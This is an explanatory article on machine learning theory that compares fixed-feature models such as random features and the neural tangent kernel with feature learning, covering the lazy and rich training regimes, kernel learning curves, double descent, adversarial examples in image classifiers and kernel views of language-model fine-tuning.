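# Feature learning, random features and kernels as explanations of generalisation and adversarial fragility in neural networks

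## Fixed features, learned features and adversarial examples

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, by gradient descent, to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of labelled examples. A network generalises if it also gives the right answers on inputs outside that training set. Machine learning theorists have long asked why large networks generalise as well as they do, and the main proposed answers concern features, the quantities that a network computes from its input on the way to its output. Some theorists hold that random features, which training does not change, already explain much of what networks do. Others hold that the useful features are the ones that training creates. Both camps have to account for two experimental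 facts, one showing a strength of neural networks and the other a weakness.

### Good predictions and tiny failures

Classical statistics gives reason to expect poor predictions from a model with more parameters than data, because it can fit anything, including noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images without any of the usual measures against overfitting. With random cropping and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy was 89.05%. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% accuracy on the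 training images, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the same as random guessing.

The architecture, the algorithm and the number of parameters were the same in both runs, so none of these can account for the good result by itself. Standard measures of a model's capacity cannot explain it either. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of functions can match random labels, and for these networks it is so close to its maximum that the bounds based on it guarantee nothing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this that even the functions training can reach do not form a simple class. The explanation has to involve the fit between real data and the way the network learns from it. It need not be specific to neural networks, because kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, can also fit random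 labels and still do well on real ones, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image $x$ and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier give that label to $x + r$. They called the resulting images adversarial examples and found them for every network and image they tried. The altered image was usually almost indistinguishable by eye from the original. One of their networks misclassified only 1.54% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors.

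So the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Harmful perturbations can also transfer between networks. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits that Szegedy and colleagues had perturbed against this network, and some adversarial examples transferred between networks that had no training images in common. This suggests that they are not just accidents of a single training run.

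### A two-layer network with fixed features

Two layers are enough to set out the dispute. Let the input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers and let the network compute

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a hidden neuron with a hidden weight vector $w_j$. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the plane perpendicular to $w_j$, and on the other side its output grows in proportion to the component of $x$ along $w_j$. The output weight $v_j$ scales this output and sets the sign of its contribution to $f(x)$. In a two-class problem, the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. A feature direction is a direction in input space to which a neuron, or the network as a whole, responds. For a single neuron, it is the direction of $w_j$.

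The random-feature model draws the hidden weights $w_j$ at random, freezes them, and trains only the output weights. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) uses this definition. The model is nonlinear in $x$ but linear in the trained weights. With a squared loss, training is therefore ordinary linear regression on the $m$ features $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$, so there are no bad local minima and a large body of statistical theory applies. However, the features do not depend on the task, and training can only change how the output layer weights them.

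### From a Taylor expansion to the neural tangent kernel

Ordinary training moves the hidden weights as well. Suppose, however, that it moves them only a little. Collect all the weights in one vector $\theta$, with initial value $\theta_0$, and expand the network to first order around that value:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The derivatives are easy to write down for two layers. Changing $v_j$ changes the output at rate $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$. Changing $w_j$ changes it at rate $v_j x$ if the neuron is on, and not at all if it is off. With $\Delta$ for the change in a weight since initialisation, and every other $v_j$ and $w_j$ at its initial value,

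$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_j \Delta v_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x) + \sum_j v_j \,\mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\; \Delta w_j \cdot x .$$

The first sum is the random-feature model. For each neuron, the second sum adds a copy of the whole input, which the neuron's initial direction switches on or off. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) writes these $md$ additional features as one long vector. Training doesn't change the switches, so a linearised network has more features than a random-feature model but is still a linear model on features fixed at initialisation.

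What does such a model do when it learns? Take one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the loss $\sum_i \ell_i(f(x_i))$. The weights change by $-\eta \sum_i \ell_i' \,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, where $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$. Put that change into the expansion, as George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, do, and the prediction at any other input $x$ changes by

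$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, \ell_i', \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced: the similarity between two inputs, given by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs. It measures how far a correction on one training example carries over to another input. The two-layer network has

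$$K(x,x') = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x') + (x \cdot x') \sum_j v_j^2 \,\mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x' > 0].$$

With many random neurons the sums settle down to averages, for which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a closed form. If the initial weights are standard normal, the output carries a factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the two inputs have length one and lie at an angle $\varphi$, it reduces to

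$$K = \frac{2(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

This similarity is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the labels, so two images with close pixel values count as similar whether or not the task gives any reason to treat them alike.

The gradients generally change as the weights move, and the kernel changes with them. But Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activation functions and their choice of scaling, the NTK tends to a deterministic kernel as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and stays constant throughout training. Training with a squared loss is then equivalent to regression with that kernel, which theorists can use to compute how test error falls as the amount of data grows. Few theorists consider this a full description of real networks.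 In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) argue that studying linear models teaches useful lessons, but acknowledge that important gaps remain.

### Why scale decides between the regimes

In the lazy regime, or kernel regime, the weights barely change during training and the network behaves like a kernel method that uses its initial NTK. In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, hidden weights and representations change substantially and adapt to the task. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) classifies training as lazy if the kernel stays constant and rich if it changes.

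Chizat and colleagues showed that the laziness in the infinite-width theorem comes from scale rather than width. Suppose that the network's output $f$ is zero at initialisation, and that we multiply it by a number $\alpha$ and train $\alpha f$. To fit labels of order one, $\alpha f$ has to change by about one. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument that this takes only a small change in the weights when $\alpha$ is large. To first order the change in output is $\alpha \,\nabla_\theta f \cdot \Delta\theta$, and the gradient does not depend on $\alpha$, so $\Delta\theta$ must be of order $1/\alpha$. The second-order term, which the linearisation drops, is then of order $\alpha \cdot (1/\alpha)^2 = 1/\alpha$. With a large $\alpha$, the network can therefore fit its data while its features barely change.

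Chizat and colleagues turn this into a general criterion for the squared loss. Let $y^*$ be the target, $Df$ the derivative of the network with respect to its weights and $D^2f$ the second derivative, all at initialisation. Training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \|f - y^*\| \,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2} \ll 1,$$

that is, if the distance still to cover is short compared with the distance over which the slope changes.

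Increasing the scale of the initial weights has the same effect as increasing $\alpha$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $\lambda$, multiplying every weight of the two-layer network by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^2$. A large multiplier also enlarges the random function that the network computes before training. Chizat and colleagues remove that function by creating neurons in pairs with equal $w_j$ and opposite $v_j$, so that their outputs cancel. Geiger and colleagues subtract the initial output instead, and report that without this step training failed to converge for large $\alpha$.

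The effect of width $m$ on the training regime depends on how the output is normalised. With a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$, wider networks train more lazily, whereas with $1/m$ the hidden weights keep moving however wide the network gets. Starting from the $1/\sqrt{m}$ convention, Geiger and colleagues found the border between the regimes at a multiplier $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the same value of $\alpha$ can put a narrow network in the feature-learning regime and a wide one in the lazy regime. Karkada (2024) warns in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* that varying the width at a fixed multiplier unintentionally shifts training from one regime towards the other. Feature learning strength, the inverse of the output's effective scale, is the quantity to compare. Some papers use a parameter that runs in the opposite direction to $\alpha$, such as $\gamma$ in *Learning richness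 modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), where a small value means lazy training.

One can also measure how lazy training was. George and colleagues count the share of ReLUs that are on for the same inputs as at initialisation, and compute how closely the kernel still matches its initial value. When a ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on CIFAR-10, both measures stayed near 1 with $\alpha = 100$ but fell steadily with $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary setting.

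### Three teacher neurons

Chizat and colleagues made the difference visible with a toy problem. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons produces the labels, and a larger "student" network learns to reproduce them. The inputs have only two dimensions, so a plot can show each of the student's hidden weight vectors as a point that moves during training. Their first version had 20 student neurons and 15 training examples, and they switched regimes through the size of the initial weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce the experiment with 200 student neurons and change the output multiplier instead:

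$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \alpha = 0.1 \ \text{ or } \ \alpha = 30.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the hidden weights grow a great deal, and their directions cluster around the three teacher directions. Neuron alignment is the turning of many neurons towards a few directions set by the data, early in training from small initialisation. At $\alpha = 30$ the hidden weights barely move from their random initial values, yet the loss falls.

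This is because, for the student to output 1, the average of $v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$ over its neurons has to be $1/\alpha$. In the first case that average is 10, so weights of ordinary size have to grow. In the second it is 1/30, which a slight change in each of 200 neurons is enough to produce.

Two dimensions make the task easy for the lazy student, however, because 200 random directions in a plane lie less than two degrees apart on average, so every teacher direction has a near neighbour among them from the start. In 100 dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given teacher direction, and the difference shows up in the predictions. With 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, Chizat and colleagues found that test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. The result is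 clear, but the task suits feature learning perfectly because the right answer consists of only three directions, and such a simple structure is not guaranteed for photographs.

### Clean accuracy and robust radius

Comparing networks on both of the original facts requires a measure of each. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions for two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$. Clean accuracy is the probability that $\mathrm{sign}\, f(x) = y$ for an unaltered test input $x$. Robust accuracy at size $\delta$ is the probability that $\mathrm{sign}\, f(x + \rho) = y$ for every perturbation $\rho$ of Euclidean length at most $\delta$. A network is $\delta$-robust if its robust accuracy at size $\delta$ tends to 1 as the dimension $d$ grows. The robust radius is the largest such $\delta$, which is the length of the largest perturbation that the classifier withstands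 on almost all inputs.

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$, a perturbation $\rho$ of length at most $\delta$ changes the output by $w \cdot \rho$, which is at most $\delta \|w\|$ in size. A correctly classified $x$ therefore stays correctly classified under any perturbation shorter than $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, its distance from the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification is parallel to $w$.

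Random noise has only a small component in that direction. Noise with the same size per pixel as an attack along $w$ typically changes the output $\sqrt{d}$ times less than the attack does, or 28 times less for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues saw this pattern in their networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that adversarial examples can arise without exotic nonlinearity. They limited the change in each pixel to $\epsilon$ instead of limiting the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. For a linear model, the worst perturbation is then $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight, and even tiny changes add up over all the pixels to affect the output. A linear classifier (logistic regression) had a 1.6% error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$.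 That perturbation has a Euclidean length of 7, so robustness figures mean little unless the norm is specified.

Near any input, the two-layer network $f$ is linear in $x$ as long as no neuron switches on or off, and its weight vector is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the neurons that are on. The most damaging small perturbation runs along that sum, so it is a combination of the same hidden weight vectors that produce the prediction. In the lazy regime these vectors are still close to their random initial values, while in the feature-learning regime they point in directions learned during training.

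### Where the positions part

Early evidence is mixed on whether learning features improves generalisation. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10 and reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training, against 61.7% in the lazy regime. But the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly. Much of the gap therefore comes from a failure to fit the training data, which they attribute to a badly conditioned kernel, so the result is weaker evidence about generalisation than the test accuracies suggest. In tests by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. Fixed features may therefore suffice for some problems, which leaves open what learned features add on the others and whether stronger feature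 learning always improves generalisation.

The dispute over fragility is even less settled. Li and colleagues attribute it to the features that gradient descent learns when a class contains several groups of similar inputs. For one type of such data, they prove that gradient descent points each neuron along an average of many group means, and that the resulting network has a much smaller robust radius than the data allow. If they are right, better features would fix the problem. But they also cite several proofs that networks with random weights, which have no learned features, have adversarial examples too, and other researchers look for the cause in the data. It remains unclear when learned features are robust and whether learning them causes fragility.

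## The case that fixed-feature models explain generalisation

Fixed features are attractive mainly because theorists can calculate what a model built on them will do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that researchers can check with simple experiments. They compare solvable models such as linearised networks to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve exactly and from which physicists learned what to look for in larger systems. On this view, a formula that predicts the numerical test error of a simplified network is more valuable than a less precise account of a realistic one.

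### Kernel ridge regression

Take $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, and a kernel $K$, which can be the NTK or some other measure of similarity. Kernel ridge regression predicts

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad a = (\mathbf{K} + \beta I)^{-1} y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities between the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta \ge 0$ is the ridge, a penalty that gives up some accuracy on the training data for a smoother function. If $\beta = 0$ and $\mathbf{K}$ has an inverse, the prediction matches every training label. A linearised network whose output starts at zero arrives at this predictor, with its NTK as the kernel and no ridge, if small steps of gradient descent reduce its squared loss to zero.

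With a single training example and no ridge, the formula reduces to $\hat f(x) = y_1 K(x, x_1)/K(x_1, x_1)$. Under the two-layer NTK given earlier, the prediction for an input at right angles to $x_1$ is 16% of $y_1$. With more examples, the matrix inverse corrects for the overlaps between them.

### How much of each function a kernel learns

To predict test error, theorists split the target function into pieces that the kernel treats separately. These are the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, which satisfy

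$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\, \phi_i(x).$$

The left side averages $\phi_i$ over all inputs $x'$, weighted by their kernel similarity to $x$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is large if $\phi_i$ takes nearly the same value on similar inputs, because the terms add up, and small if $\phi_i$ keeps changing sign among them, because the terms cancel. An eigenmode is an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue, and any reasonable target is a sum $f = \sum_i v_i \phi_i$.

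*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) divides the average test error into one contribution from each mode. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the result in a simple form. On average over training sets, the predictor contains mode $i$ with coefficient $L_i v_i$, where the learned fraction $L_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{and } \kappa \text{ solves} \quad \sum_i L_i + \frac{\beta}{\kappa} = n.$$

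The kernel learns modes with eigenvalues well above the threshold $\kappa$ almost completely and modes with eigenvalues well below it hardly at all. If $\kappa = 0.1$, the kernel learns $1/1.1$, or 91%, of a mode with eigenvalue 1, and $0.01/0.11$, or 9%, of a mode with eigenvalue 0.01. Chizat and colleagues use the same letter for their laziness criterion, which is unrelated.

More data lowers the threshold. If the $i$th eigenvalue is $1/i^2$ and there is no ridge, $\kappa$ falls from 0.1 at between four and five examples to 0.001 at about 49. With about 49 examples, the kernel has learned 91% of the tenth mode, whose eigenvalue is 0.01. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that regression without a ridge learns the $n$ modes with the largest eigenvalues from $n$ examples.

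There is a threshold even without a ridge because the many modes that are too weak to learn act together like an extra ridge, and hold back the learning of the others. Multiplying the equation for $\kappa$ by $\kappa/n$ gives $\kappa = (\beta + \sum_i \kappa L_i)/n$, and a mode with an eigenvalue far below $\kappa$ adds about $\lambda_i$ to this sum.

With no ridge, the learned fractions add up to exactly $n$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this without approximation, for any kernel and any complete set of orthogonal functions. A kernel can therefore get better at some functions only by getting worse at others, and no kernel is good at everything. What matters is whether it spends its budget on the functions that make up the task. The expected squared error on test inputs is

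$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i (1 - L_i)^2 v_i^2 + s^2\Big),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. The factor in front measures how far the predictor overfits that noise.

This offers an answer to the puzzle of random labels, which Zhang and colleagues' network fitted as perfectly as real ones. Kernel regression without a ridge also fits both. But random labels are pure noise, so fitting them doesn't help predict the labels of new inputs, while real labels tend to have most of their weight on modes with large eigenvalues. Generalisation therefore depends on the coefficients $v_i$ as well as the eigenvalues, and two tasks with the same images and the same kernel can have very different coefficients. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) likewise notes that theories based only on how fast the eigenvalues decay may oversimplify.

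The error formula, unlike the budget, is an approximation. Its derivation treats the values of the eigenfunctions on random inputs as independent Gaussian variables, which is not true of any realistic dataset. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared its predictions with kernel regression and with trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each, on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both still agreed closely with the predictions, and in one experiment the agreement held down to a width of 20. These problems were small, but other researchers, whom the paper cites, found similar agreement for the kernels of residual networks on CIFAR-100.

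### Why simple functions come first

For common kernels, the modes with large eigenvalues are simple functions. This tendency to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones is a form of spectral bias, and a one-dimensional example shows where it comes from. Let the inputs be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\gamma$, and let the kernel be $K(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2}$, with a width $\sigma$ much greater than the spread of the data. Then

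$$K(x,x') \approx 1 + \frac{xx'}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(xx')^2}{2\sigma^4} + \cdots$$

Each additional power of $x$ comes with another small factor, so the eigenfunctions are close to polynomials of increasing degree. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) find in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* that the polynomial of degree $p$ has an eigenvalue of about $(\gamma/\sigma^2)^p$. If $\gamma/\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\kappa$ is again 0.1, the kernel learns about 91% of a constant, 50% of a straight line and 9% of a parabola.

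They extend this to data with many dimensions and to any rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one that depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The NTK of a wide fully connected network is of this kind. Let $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ be the variances of the data along its principal directions, the perpendicular directions that account for most of its variation. A polynomial with degree $p_i$ in direction $i$, and total degree $p$, has an eigenvalue of approximately

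$$\lambda \approx c_p\, \gamma_1^{p_1} \gamma_2^{p_2} \cdots,$$

where the constants $c_p$ depend on the kernel. Such a kernel therefore learns most easily those functions that have a low degree and vary along the directions in which the data vary most.

Karkada and colleagues proved this in two limiting cases for Gaussian data, then tested it on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They used the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial expansion of the target to predict how test error falls with the number of examples, without having to build the table of similarities. The predictions matched the measured errors on tasks such as telling vehicles from animals.

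This is impressive, but the forecast requires many labelled images. The researchers used 80,000 to estimate the expansion, and they acknowledge that a complete expansion would be as hard to obtain as a solution to the original problem. However, the same expansion can be used for many kernels. The approximation also fails for narrow kernels and gets worse on simpler data such as MNIST. In some experiments, the researchers rescaled the images, which brought the data closer to the theory's assumptions.

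The same eigenvalues also help predict how quickly networks that do learn features will learn a function. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime on one polynomial at a time, and the training times followed the order that the kernel theory predicts. Training time grew roughly as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the polynomial's eigenvalue. With a fixed kernel it would grow as $1/\lambda$, because gradient descent reduces the error in a mode at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would therefore take 100 times as long to learn with a fixed kernel, but it took these networks only about 10 times as long. A preference for simple functions thus does not require learned features, but learning features seems to greatly reduce the time needed to learn harder functions.

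### Double descent and early stopping

Fixed-feature models also reproduce some of the odd behaviour of neural networks, such as double descent. In double descent, a model's test error falls as it gains parameters, rises to a peak when it has just enough parameters to fit the training data, and then falls again. Classical statistics accounts for the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

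A random-feature model with $m$ hidden neurons has at most $m$ modes with nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose there is no ridge and, for simplicity, all $m$ eigenvalues are equal. If $m < n$, the model learns every mode completely and the overfitting factor is $n/(n-m)$. If $m > n$, the learned fractions of the $m$ modes sum to $n$, so each is $n/m$, and the factor becomes $m/(m-n)$. With 100 examples, the model multiplies label noise by 2 at 50 neurons, 100 at 99 neurons, 101 at 101 neurons, 2 at 200 neurons, and 1.1 at 1,000 neurons.

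At the peak in test error, exactly one choice of output weights fits all the labels, noise included, and those weights may have to be very large. Beyond the peak, many choices fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Real random-feature models have unequal eigenvalues, but the peak has the same cause. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trace it to a sharp drop in the eigenvalues near the $n$th, which commits the whole learning budget to the first $n$ modes. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak.

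A second observation has a similar explanation. When a network is trained for a fixed number of steps, its test error hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless that set is so small that the network has already fitted it. In kernel regression, stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge, with a training time of $n/\beta$. Early in training, $\kappa$ is about one divided by the training time, so extra examples make no difference, but later the number of examples determines $\kappa$ and extra training makes no difference. The curves for kernel regression on MNIST look strikingly like those for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They match only in shape, because the datasets differ, but the match still means that neither phenomenon is evidence of feature learning by itself.

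### Kernels on photographs

A fixed-feature model can explain the shape of a learning curve without matching a good network's accuracy. In the years after the NTK appeared, researchers computed infinite-width kernels for many architectures and tested them on images. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarises a large 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which the kernels often did better than finite-width networks, but ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels.

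Rotation-invariant kernels do worse than convolutional networks on images partly for reasons unrelated to feature learning. Such a kernel gives the same predictions when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, so it cannot use information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks have that information built into their architecture. A fair test of feature learning has to keep the architecture fixed, as Chizat and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues did. Their convolutional networks still did better on CIFAR-10 when they learned features, though much of the 28-percentage-point gap that Chizat and colleagues found arose because the lazy network fit its training images poorly.

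Fixed kernels are a serious model of fully connected networks but a much weaker model of the networks people use for photographs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues value linearised networks as a source of insight, but acknowledge that these models miss strong feature learning and often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

### Fine-tuning language models

The linear approximation has found a more practical use in fine-tuning, which means training a network a little further on a specific task after it has been trained on a large dataset. The weights start close to a good solution, so they may not have to move far. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with $10^8$ or more parameters does not overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples. Across 14 language tasks, they found that training often, but not always,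 behaved like a kernel method if they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to induce the linear regime. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their pretrained values, and proved a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can then drift from its linearisation. They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The results for SST-2, a task of classifying text as positive or negative, were as follows.

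| Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Distance from the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Accuracy barely falls up to a penalty of 10, so the weights don't need to move far for this task. The evidence for linearity is weaker. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduces the distance the weights move by 87%, but reduces the gap to the linearised model by only 18%, and a slight penalty widens that gap.

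Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the NTK to predict performance before any fine-tuning. They computed its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both, from just 32 examples. When they fine-tuned the same set of weights on four tasks, accuracy was higher on tasks with a lower condition number. On the largest dataset, the calculation took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for the fine-tuning. However, the condition number was a poor guide to which layers to train. On a set of film reviews, two choices of layers had condition numbers of 179 and 5,899 but accuracies of 89.56% and 89.50%.

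Even if fine-tuning were perfectly linear, this would not show that random features explain generalisation. The gradients that define the kernel come from a pretrained network, which learned its features before they were held fixed for fine-tuning. The results support kernels as a description of how a trained network adapts to a new task, but do not explain how it learned useful features in the first place.

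### Do lazy networks learn features after all?

Critics of the kernel picture object that it leaves out feature learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note that researchers disagree on how to define feature learning, but agree that it at least requires the activations of hidden neurons on a given input to change during training. In the infinite-width NTK limit, these activations stay fixed throughout training.

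St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute this. They accept that each neuron's activation stays near its initial value, but argue that the layer as a whole still moves and that this is where to look for features. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a word-prediction task and measured the change in the last hidden layer. The change had a Euclidean length of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. They also argue that the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them, changes during training even as the width goes to infinity.

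But the standard account predicts a change that doesn't vanish. Let the output be $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j v_j h_j(x)$, where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer and both $v_j$ and $h_j$ are of order one. If every $h_j$ shifts by about $1/\sqrt m$ in the direction that $v_j$ favours, the output changes by about one. The vector of shifts also has length about one, while the vector of activations has length about $\sqrt m$. The relative change in the layer is therefore about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 1% for 10,000 neurons and goes to zero as the width grows. Changes in the inner products must also be measured relative to their size, which grows in proportion to $m$. Showing that the inner products are not constant doesn't show that they change by a noticeable fraction.

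Another problem is that the networks in the experiment may not have been training lazily. Dividing the change in the layer by $\sqrt m$ gives a typical shift per neuron of 0.049 at the smaller width and 0.061 at the larger. The largest shift of any single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138. If the networks had been approaching the lazy limit, both figures should have fallen by a factor of about 1.7. In their theoretical discussion, St-Arnaud and colleagues also keep the last hidden layer at a finite width while the other layers grow, and individual neurons in a finite layer can keep moving by noticeable amounts.

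Their criticism of an earlier experiment by Yang and Hu is stronger. In that experiment, word representations from an infinitely wide NTK network scored close to zero on word analogies. The network had one hidden layer and a separate input for each word, so the representations of any two words were necessarily random and unrelated. With a second hidden layer and ReLUs, the representations are correlated from the start. But this correlation comes from the architecture, not the task, and we cannot tell from how far a layer moves whether its new activations are more useful.

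St-Arnaud and colleagues' formula for the trained infinite-width network uses only the kernel at initialisation. In that limit, the network therefore makes predictions using a measure of similarity that never adapts to the task, however one describes the movement in the hidden layers. They also do not claim that the NTK outperforms scalings under which wide networks learn features.

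## The case that learned directions explain generalisation

A fixed kernel measures similarity between inputs in a way that doesn't adapt to the task, so it can need more training examples than a model that learns features. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates but its label depends on only one direction among them. A network that found this direction could ignore the rest of the input and solve a one-dimensional problem, while a fixed kernel would still compare inputs in all 100 dimensions. The main argument for feature learning makes this idea precise with bounds on how many training examples each kind of model needs.

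### Targets that depend on a few directions

A single-index target is a function $f^*(x) = g(u \cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown unit vector and $g$ is an unknown function of one variable. A multi-index target, $f^*(x) = g(u_1 \cdot x, \dots, u_r \cdot x)$, depends on $r$ directions, with $r$ much smaller than the dimension $d$ of $x$. Chizat and colleagues' teacher network with three hidden neurons is an example with $r = 3$.

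Theorists usually assume that the coordinates of the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Such inputs look the same in every direction, so only the labels contain information about $u$. The Hermite polynomials

$$\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z, \qquad \mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1, \qquad \mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z, \qquad \dots$$

are convenient building blocks for $g$, because no two of them are correlated when $z$ is standard normal. Linear regression therefore learns nothing about the target $\mathrm{He}_3(u \cdot x)$, even with unlimited data.

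### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* gives a lower bound on the error of every rotation-invariant kernel when the inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which closely resembles the Gaussian case in high dimensions. For any whole number $\ell$ and small $\delta > 0$, if $d$ is large, such a kernel with at most $d^{\ell + 1 - \delta}$ examples can do no better than the best polynomial of degree $\ell$. To learn $x_1^3 - 3x_1$ it needs about $d^3$ examples, or 1,000,000 if $d = 100$, and with far fewer it does no better than a constant prediction. The bound covers the NTK of infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth.

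The learning budget from the previous section explains why. Rotating the sphere turns one cubic mode into another, so a rotation-invariant kernel must give them all the same eigenvalue. There are 171,600 independent cubic modes in 100 dimensions, and the learned fractions of all modes sum to at most the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the kernel can learn at most 5.8% of each cubic mode. If the target is one of these modes, at least 89% of its variance remains unexplained.

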